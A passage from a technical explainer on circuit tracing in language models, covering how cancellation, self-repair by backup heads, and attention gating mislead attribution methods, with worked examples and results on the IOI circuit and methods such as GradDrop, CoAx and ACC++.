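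3. Estimate the effect of every component from the new slopes, and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the L layers.
5. Add up the L estimates for each component and divide by L − 1. The divisor is not L because a component's estimate is always zero when its own layer is fixed.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect path runs through layer 9. Fixing layer 9 removes the −9.9 and gives an estimate of 10. Fixing the component's own layer gives 0, and fixing any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.1. The final score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1, ten times the original estimate. This score matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence. If the two paths had cancelled perfectly, GradDrop would still have given the component a score of about 0.9. GradDrop is meant to produce a list of candidates, which researchers then check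 by patching them one at a time.

GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the calculation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia 12B with a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a counterfactual prompt about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect. The indirect effects of these two neurons must therefore have offset most of their direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

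GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because paths that nearly cancel on one pair of prompts often do not on another. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary attribution patching on large sets of prompts and adding GradDrop on single pairs. For attention heads, most of the improvement on the Barcelona prompt came from a separate correction for how heads compute their attention weights.

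Averaging across prompts can introduce a different kind of cancellation. If removing a component lowers the output by 3 on one prompt and raises it by 3 on another, its average effect is zero although it matters on both. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of the effect on each prompt pair before averaging.

They also found GradDrop less useful for estimating the effects of individual connections. If one connection out of a component has an effect of +10 and another has an effect of −9, both appear in the results and a researcher can see them cancel. A trace that keeps signed connections also shows the cancellation, unless it drops one of the two connections first.

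### How common is cancellation?

Cancellation may be more common in newer models than the evidence from GPT-2 suggests. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If two vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

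When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This again resembles 10u − 9u, where both terms depend on the same source. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so results on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small provide little evidence about how well tracing works when contributions cancel in this way.

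A later component can even remove more than an earlier one added. If a head adds 3 to the answer's logit and this causes a later head to subtract 4, the first head has a direct contribution of +3 but a total effect of −1. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists this sign reversal among the errors of scoring heads by their direct path to the output.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much cancels in the final sum. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. This ratio is 3 in the example with 10, −9 and 2. A prediction seemed to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output) when Oskin used the total of all absolute contributions as the baseline, but it depended on dozens when the baseline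 was the net contribution.

Claims about sparsity are sensitive to the choice of denominator. In the example, the term 10u is 48% of the absolute total but 333% of the net output. If we added terms only until they reached 90% of the net output, we would stop after this one and leave out both −9u and 2u. A short list of terms chosen this way may therefore sum to a value far from the actual logit.

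Cancellation was much worse at the inputs of components than at the final output. About a dozen earlier components accounted for 90% of a neuron's net input, but it took many thousands to account for 90% of the total when contributions were summed by absolute size. The second count was roughly 1,000 times the first, compared with about 20 times at the final output. Ranking contributions by absolute size is therefore likely to become less reliable once a trace moves back from the logits.

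### Do suppressing components belong in the explanation?

McDougall and colleagues argue that attribution methods that find only positive components cannot give faithful explanations. Oskin, by contrast, argues that most negative contributions are a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping it organised, rather than a rival circuit. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, whatever the model is about to predict.

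Oskin supports this with an ablation experiment on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The model typically chose the same token when only eight neurons or attention channels were kept at the position of the prediction and all others there were set to zero. Keeping eight random ones did not preserve the choice in any of the 115 predictions tested. This is good evidence that most of the cancelling terms are not needed to select the top token. But the model can pass this test with a different level of confidence, and changing confidence is one of the main effects of suppression.

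The IOI circuit gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit was off by 0.46. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore allow the suppressing heads to be left out. But the smaller circuit responded quite differently from the model when the researchers ablated random sets or whole groups of its heads, which made its incompleteness easier to show.

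Some of the disagreement comes from treating an input's small net effect as if it were the suppressing component's effect. In 10u − 9u + 2v, with u = v = 1, the input u has a net effect of only 1, but removing the component that subtracts 9u changes the output from 3 to 12. Anyone who might edit or ablate that component therefore needs to know about it. The net effect of 1 is the relevant number for someone who can only change u.

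Leaving out a suppressing component is easier to justify if it always removes the same fraction of what another component writes. A researcher could then replace 10u − 9u with u and predict the output equally well on every prompt. Some corrections between neighbouring layers may be of this kind, and listing them all would make a trace much longer but no more informative. Copy suppression is different because it depends on the text. Head 10.7 makes a word less likely mainly when the model is already predicting it and it has appeared earlier in the text, so replacing the two contributions with their sum would hide the condition under which the prediction changes.

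## What happens when components back each other up?

Removing a component may change nothing because another component can do the same job. The simplest case is an output with a ceiling, such as

y = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2 and the output is 1. A greedy trace with k = 2 finds both components, because each contributes 1 to the sum. Setting either one to zero lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so ablating components one at a time finds neither. Attribution patching also finds neither, because the output has a slope of zero whenever the sum is above 1.

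A backup can also be inactive until something goes wrong. Suppose

b = ReLU(1 − a)

y = a + b

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With a = 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Setting a to zero raises b to 1, so y stays at 1. The trace finds a, which supplied the whole output, and misses b, which contributed nothing. Single ablation again finds neither, and only removing both reveals b.

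| Network | Component | Contribution | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both active | b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tracing does better than single ablation in both networks, but it is still incomplete in the one with the dormant backup. There, it correctly shows where the output came from but wrongly suggests that removing component a would remove the output.

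Patching in the other direction helps only when both components are active. If a counterfactual run sets both to zero, restoring either one returns the output to 1. In the network with the dormant backup, a counterfactual that sets a to zero turns on b, so the output is already 1 and restoring a does not change it.

### Self-repair in language models

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were the first clear example of this in a language model. Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, then labelled the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logit difference as backups. Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came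 from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any single part.

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

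For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. It should normally be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers use. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top answer also lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes make the ablation look less harmful, but only layer 20's increased contribution fits the usual idea of a backup.

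Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

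Some of it comes from layer normalisation instead of other components, because the factor S that divides the residual stream grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, which changes the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. If no other component changes,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in contribution

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling by 2% makes up for more than half of the lost contribution.

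Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct contributions. A small effect from removing a component therefore doesn't prove that a trace has missed a backup. They also attributed part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components write, but erase less after an ablation. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so a list of compensating neurons from one prompt may be of little use on another.

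### Searching after the main components are gone

If a backup becomes active only after an ablation, it makes sense to look for it in the ablated model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for this, called CoAx:

1. Choose a primary set of components, such as the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each other head in turn and measure how much the logits change.
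3. Ablate the primary set. Then ablate each other head as well, and measure how much the logits change from this new starting point.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 3.

In the network with b = ReLU(1 − a), removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is removed, so b's score is 1. A component whose removal has the same effect in both states scores 0, however large that effect is.

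Gong and colleagues prove that this extra step is sometimes unavoidable. Let

y = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it has been removed. Another component, n, has no connection to the output, and b and n both have an activation of 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b and n do. Both components then have the same activation (1), the same derivative (0) and the same single-ablation effect (0), so any score based on these three numbers must treat them alike. Once q is 0, the output equals b. Removing b now costs 1 and removing n costs nothing.

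The proof applies to perfectly dormant backups and to scores that look at one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding a backup from the weights or by comparing its behaviour with that of other components.

Gong and colleagues tested how well CoAx identifies the eight backup name movers. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5, and CoAx scored 0.941. The best attribution score from the intact model, attribution patching with GradDrop, reached 0.665, and single ablation reached 0.603.

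Comparing the model before and after ablation matters more than exactly how effects are measured. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their GradDrop score after removing the name movers, the AUC was 0.938. Ranking heads only by their effects in the ablated model gave an AUC of 0.758, because that ranking also includes heads that were already important before the ablation.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups, and its top 20 included about six of them.

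The real backups were also easier to find than the proof might suggest. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers in the intact model. This ranking scored 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

### What replaces the name movers?

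Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they set the three name movers to zero. The table shows these contributions. They do not add up exactly to the logit difference because other parts of the network also contribute.

| | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
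| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers directly contributed almost as much as the entire logit difference, yet removing them reduced that difference by only 0.28, or 11%. A trace that ranks contributions would therefore put this group near the top, even though ablating the whole group makes it look unimportant.

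The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57. They provided only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution went from negative to positive. These heads include the negative name movers, so reduced suppression probably accounts for much of the change.

Removing the eight backups but keeping the name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). This resembles the network with the dormant backup, but the redundancy is only partial, and about half of the logit difference remained even without all eleven.

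To check that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs so they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they held CoAx's top eight heads instead, so these heads do help compensate, even though only half of them are on the original list. With eight random heads, it fell by 0.27 on average, but with a large spread.

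CoAx needs someone to supply the primary set. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the backups' AUC fell to about 0.40. Adding one unrelated head to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving heads out did little harm, and a single name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94. A greedy trace could supply the primary set, and these results suggest that a short list of the strongest contributors would be safer than a long one.

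The evidence outside this circuit is weaker because no other model has a documented list of backups. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small that covered four kinds of heads, the CoAx scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed induction heads together with the heads that CoAx selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing random heads, but on average CoAx no longer had an advantage over GradDrop.

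### Backups or counterweights?

A component can seem to compensate for an ablation without taking over the ablated component's role. Suppose one component outputs a = 1 and a later component always outputs c = −0.5a. Setting a to 0 changes c from −0.5 to 0, an increase of 0.5. A dormant backup that rises from 0 to 0.5 would produce the same increase, but c rises only because there is no longer a signal for it to offset.

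Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair generally is. Removing a signal gives only two measurements, with and without it, which cannot show whether another component switches on or responds in proportion. They therefore varied the signal gradually. Their dose λ is +1 when a component has its normal value and −1 when it has its value from a partner prompt with the opposite answer. At 0, it is halfway between the two. For each later component, they measured the removal effect E at several doses and fitted a straight line:

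E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it helps more as the signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on. The term "own" is the part of the effect that does not depend on the dose.

In their main experiments, four models with 7–9 billion parameters judged factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53–57% of the difference between the right and wrong verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues then selected later neurons and directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Of the 81 that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

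For example, a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B had an effect of −2.1 in the intact model, so it worked against the right verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the main neurons far past their opposite values, its effect rose to +3.9.

A counterweight like c has a negative contribution in the normal run, so a trace that ranks terms by absolute size can include it. But no ranking of contributions will show the backup b = ReLU(1 − a), because it contributes nothing in that run. If most self-repair comes from counterweights, keeping the negative terms would solve much of the problem.

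However, a straight line is not enough to distinguish a component that was opposing the right answer from one that was dormant. As a falls from 1 to 0, ReLU(1 − a) equals 1 − a, which is also a straight line with a negative slope. The dose experiments are evidence against backups that switch on abruptly, but not against dormant ones that take over gradually. The effect in the intact model, own + γ, is a better guide. It should be negative for an opposing component and near zero for a dormant one.

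The straight line is also an approximation. It predicted the effects at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of their variance depending on the model, but a slightly curved line did better. Beyond λ = −1 the effects levelled off, and the straight line overestimated them. Because the components were chosen by vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is also weak evidence of how common each is in the model as a whole.

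### Do the results on the IOI circuit conflict?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on IOI. Their intervention could reach ten heads of the published circuit in layers 10 and 11, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. This seems to contradict the idea that dormant heads take over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues further complicate that idea with their finding that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

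The studies did not perform the same experiment, though.

| Study | Heads changed first | Replacement | What the researchers measured in other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Average over sentences with three different names | Direct influence on the logit difference |
| Gong and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Zero | Growth in the effect on all logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Values from a sentence with three different names | Change in the removal effect |
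| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.6 and 9.9 | Values on a scale towards those from the same sentence with the names exchanged | Slope of the removal effect |

Exchanging the names removes a signal, but at λ = −1 it also makes heads 9.6 and 9.9 support "John", while the third name mover, 10.0, can still respond. Sentences with three different names remove the information about "Mary" and "John" without adding support for either. Wang and colleagues also chose their backups by how much influence the heads had after the ablation, so a head that had contributed a moderate amount all along could make the list even if the ablation did not affect it.

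Comparing individual heads shows that the measurements of Ahmad and colleagues and of Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree quite well.

| Head | Removal effect with and without the name movers (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Slope γ (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7, a negative name mover | −1.25 and +0.27 | −0.886 |
| 11.2, a backup | −0.36 and +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2, a backup | +0.05 and +0.31 | −0.084 |
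| 10.6, a backup | Rises by 0.10 | −0.012, not reliably different from zero |
| 11.9, a backup | Rises by 0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10, a backup | Changes by at most 0.02 | −0.018 |
| 10.1, a backup | Changes by at most 0.02 | −0.004, not reliably different from zero |

The three heads with the steepest slopes are also the three whose effects change most when the name movers are removed, and they rank in the same order in both experiments. Head 10.1 barely responds in either.

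The disagreement is mostly about how to describe these responses. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the counterweight account well, since both lower the logit difference in the intact model and raise it once the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 has a negative slope, so it counts as a counterweight by the formal definition, but it looks more like a backup because it raises the logit difference slightly in the intact model and more after the removal.

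Heads 10.1 and 10.10 do not fit either description because they do roughly the same job throughout. Head 9.0 runs in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so it receives no information about whether these name movers are working and could not take over from them. These three heads are better described as extra contributors, and a trace with a low enough threshold could find them in the intact model.

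The different interventions also help explain why the restoration effect of head 9.9 (2.575) is so much larger than its removal effect (0.294). The restoration experiment starts from a sentence that contains neither "Mary" nor "John". No other head is copying "Mary", and the negative name movers probably cannot suppress the name because they have no earlier "Mary" to attend to. Head 9.9 can therefore raise the logit difference with almost no interference. In the removal experiment, other heads still copy "Mary" from the sentence, and the negative name movers suppress the name less when 9.9 stops supporting it.

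Gong and colleagues found that removing all three name movers together had an effect of 0.28, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.30. If the other two made up for the loss of 9.9, as in the network with y = min(1, a + b), the combined effect should be much larger than the sum. Most of the compensation must therefore come from elsewhere in the model.

### Shared work in small sorting models

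Redundancy can also distort comparisons between a ranking and the ablations meant to check it. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 16 heads and four MLPs to sort or reverse lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked the 20 components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. In individual sorting models, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

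Ye then examined the sorting models' components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In two of the ten models, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero. Ye concludes that the components share a function and can compensate for one another.

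Ye's ranking uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, not the component's contribution, so this result doesn't test greedy tracing. If a component adds wx to the output, its contribution is wx, but the gradient with respect to w is proportional to x. A component with w = 0 contributes nothing and can still have a large gradient. The low correlation on sorting shows that weight gradients predict the effects of single ablations poorly, and a ranking by contribution might have done better or worse.

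Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but that figure divides the loss from ablating several components together (43.8 points) by the average loss from ablating one (3.1 points). A fair comparison would use the sum of the separate losses. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 such heads per model, so if the joint test covered only these heads, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points and the ratio would be about 4. In another of Ye's tests, ablating only the two most extreme components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, also about four times the 6.2 points expected from two average components.

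Even a ratio of 4 may overstate the redundancy. Ye selected these components partly because ablating them separately did little damage, which makes their separate losses look small. Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place. Two ablations could each weaken the model's preference for the right number without changing its answer, but change the answer when combined. That would look like redundancy even if their effects on the logits were additive.

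The joint ablation shows that the models depend on these components as a group, so their high rank was partly justified, although Ye calls them "bloats" because their gradient scores seem too high. Single ablation was more misleading than the gradient here. Anyone who used it to check a ranking would have rejected these components, even though removing them together cuts the model's accuracy by more than half.

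## What is missed when a component selects instead of adding?

Some components contribute little to an output themselves but control whether, or from where, other information gets through. In this example, s is a signal and g is a gate that is open at 1 and closed at 0:

y = ReLU(5s − 100(1 − g))

With s = g = 1, the signal contributes 5, the gating term contributes 0, and y is 5. A greedy trace keeps the signal and drops the gate at any threshold above zero. But closing the gate changes the sum to 5 − 100 = −95, so y falls to 0.

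Multiplying out the bracket gives the same function in another form:

y = ReLU(5s + 100g − 100)

Now g contributes 100, twenty times as much as s, and a trace with k = 1 keeps the gate and drops the signal. The function has not changed, so the contribution of g depends on how we write the sum.

In a real network, the weights determine which form applies. The first form describes a neuron that receives input from a suppressor with activation 1 − g, and the second describes a neuron that receives g directly and has a bias of −100. Two networks can therefore respond identically to s and g but produce different traces.

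The effects are the same in both forms. The table uses a counterfactual run with s = g = 0.

| | Contribution in the first form | Contribution in the second form | Removal effect | Restoration effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

Subtracting each term's value on the counterfactual run would give g a score of 100 in either form. This would fix the inconsistency but still overstate the effect of g, because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Attribution patching also gives 100, since the slope of y with respect to g is 100 while the gate is open.

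### Attention weights as gates

Each term in an attention head's output is a weight multiplied by a value. Most of the tracing methods described earlier hold the weights fixed, so they trace where the value came from but not what set the weight.

Suppose a head at the end of the IOI sentence can attend to only two tokens, "Mary" and "John". Copying "Mary" in full would raise the logit difference by 3, and copying "John" in full would lower it by 3. The head computes an attention score for each token from the head's query and the token's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. An earlier component, A, raises both scores by 10, and another, B, lowers the score of "John" by 4.

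The scores are then 10 and 6, which gives "Mary" a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. The head adds 3 × 0.982 − 3 × 0.018 = 2.89 to the logit difference. A trace that holds the attention weights fixed attributes almost all of this to the token "Mary" and none to B. But without B, both names would have a weight of 0.5 and the head would add nothing to the logit difference.

Anthropic's attribution graphs originally had this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "Sally", and the graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The edge shows where the name came from but not why the model attended to it. According to the paper, this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

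To solve this, Kamath and colleagues also split up the attention score. A score multiplies a query by a key, and both are sums of features, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of query and key features. For "Sally", the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

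In another example, the answer depended almost entirely on selection. The model was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow or, in a second version, whether it is red. Both graphs led back to fairly generic features at the word "banana", with no clear reason why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

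Splitting up a score does not fully explain an attention weight, because tokens compete for attention. In the two-name example, the largest term in the score of "Mary" is the 10 from A, but A raises both scores equally, so removing it does not change the attention weights. B does not appear in the score of "Mary", so a researcher would have to examine the score of "John" to find it. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out such inhibitory effects.

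A strong query can also have no effect. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into simple parts, one part of the query weights responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "are", but makes no difference to the model on some of these tokens. It affects attention only if an earlier token has a matching key.

### IOI heads that act through interaction

Nine heads in the IOI circuit (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) mainly provide information for selection. Their signal about the repeated name reaches the name movers through the S-inhibition heads.

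Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured the effects of these heads with counterfactual sentences that contain three different names. All nine had restoration effects near zero, so their removal effects consisted almost entirely of interaction, the part that depends on the state of other components. By removal effect, they ranked between 2nd and 26th of the model's 144 heads, so a list of the top 26, the size of the published circuit, includes all nine. By restoration effect, they ranked between 19th and 139th, and only head 5.5 made the top 26, with an effect of 0.020.

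A signal to avoid "John" probably can't help in these counterfactual sentences because they contain no "Mary" to copy, just as opening the gate g does nothing when s is zero. Name mover 9.9 does well in the same test because its restored output already contains the name it selected in the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that a restored component carries the results of normal inputs from all earlier layers.

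Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed heads in pairs. In all 36 pairs that combined one of these nine heads with one of the four S-inhibition heads, removing one head reduced the effect of removing the other by between 0.004 and 0.503. We would expect this if the heads form a chain, because breaking a chain in a second place does little further damage.

Whether a greedy trace finds these heads depends on its scoring rule. A trace that starts from the logit difference and holds the attention weights fixed goes from a name mover straight to the token "Mary". Nothing in that rule leads it to the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads write their signal. Ferrando and Voita's rule instead scores everything written at the last position, including the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which lead back to the second "John". This may be one reason their traces overlap with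 the published circuit even with the attention weights held fixed. But the traces show only that the S-inhibition heads contribute to the final vector, not that they direct the name movers' attention.

### AND and OR arrangements

The gate at the start of this section needs both of its inputs, which makes it an AND arrangement. In an OR arrangement, either input is enough, as with the redundant components in y = min(1, a + b). Heimersheim and Nanda point out that each direction of patching reveals only one of these arrangements:

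| Arrangement | Removing one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output is lost | Nothing returns |
| OR | Nothing is lost | The output returns |
| Addition | Part of the output is lost | Part of the output returns |

They illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. The counterfactual prompts are random words.

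- **Removal** finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, because the answer needs all of them.
- **Restoration** finds only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" without "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" has the opposite problem.

The same difference appears when patching single connections. Restoring two of them, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings back the answer, because the head then passes on "Nobel" by itself. When removing connections instead, a researcher has to leave three intact to keep the answer, including the one from the head to the neuron. Restoring a cross-section of the circuit can therefore be enough, but removal has to leave the whole circuit intact.

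A ranking of contributions cannot distinguish AND from OR, just as it could not distinguish the threshold from the ceiling in the earlier example.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort a circuit's connections by patching in both directions, building one circuit by removal and another by restoration. Connections found only by removal count as AND, those found only by restoration count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER, meaning their effects add up.

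They also explain why an automated search can find part of an OR arrangement by removing inputs. Removing the first input doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input. Removing the other one then makes the output disappear, so the search keeps it. The order of the search alone determines which input is kept.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to IOI in GPT-2 small, using an automated patching algorithm. AND connections into a component typically came from heads with different functions, while OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function. This fits the idea that heads with different functions depend on one another and heads with the same function can replace one another. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did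 little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

However, if one of the two circuits is much larger than the other, ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues gave both circuits the same number of connections. One search method also found nearly equal numbers of all three types while another found far more ADDER connections, so we can't infer from these results how common gating is.

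The three types also do not cover suppression. The negative name movers have positive interactions, as do the nine heads that signal the repeated name. But removing an S-inhibition head reduces the harm from the negative name movers, which raises their removal effects, while it lowers the removal effects of the nine heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only the relationship with the nine heads fits the AND/OR description. The sign of a single head's interaction is therefore not enough to identify a gate.

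### A greedy method for tracing attention

Some greedy methods trace the causes of attention directly. The difficulty is that nearly every earlier head writes something that affects a later head's query or key. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found a way to separate the important parts. The attention score for a destination token d, which does the attending, and a source token s is

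score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the destination and source tokens, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The second expression comes from the singular value decomposition of Ω, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part pairs a direction in the destination's stream (uₖ) with one in the source's (vₖ), with strength σₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 parts, but on IOI prompts 20 or fewer usually accounted for the score, and often only two or three did.

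In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella developed this into a tracing method called ACC. ACC replaced the non-linear softmax with a linear substitute, which their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines as a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. But the substitute can credit signals that barely matter. Lowering a competing token's score by 4 changes the substitute by the same amount even if that token's score was already so low that it received almost no attention.

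ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the actual attention weights:

1. Start with the heads that directly affect the answer's logit, and choose a pair of tokens between which one of them attends.
2. Write the residual stream at the destination as a sum of the outputs of earlier components.
3. Split each output along the directions uₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
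4. Score each candidate by its influence on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove the candidate with the highest score and recalculate the weight. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates become edges in the trace.
6. Do the same on the source side with the directions vₖ.
7. Move to the earlier heads that wrote these signals and repeat.

A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small receives the outputs of 118 earlier components, which gives 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates on the destination side alone. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is 0.18 at the end of the 14-token sentence about Mary and John.

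Integrated gradients averages a slope along a path instead of measuring it at one point. ACC++ multiplies all of a head's attention scores by t and increases t from 0, where every token gets equal attention, to 1, where the weights have their actual values. If a candidate adds cⱼ to the score of token j, its own score is

∫₀¹ p_s(t) (c_s − Σⱼ pⱼ(t) cⱼ) dt

where pⱼ(t) is the attention weight of token j at that point on the path. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score with what it adds on average to all tokens, weighted by attention.

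In the two-name example, A adds 10 to both scores, so the bracket is 10 − 10 = 0 throughout and A gets no credit. B gets 0.48, the entire increase in the weight of "Mary" from 0.5 to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ stops after removing B, because the weight has fallen to 0.5, and so it finds the signal that fixed-weight tracing missed.

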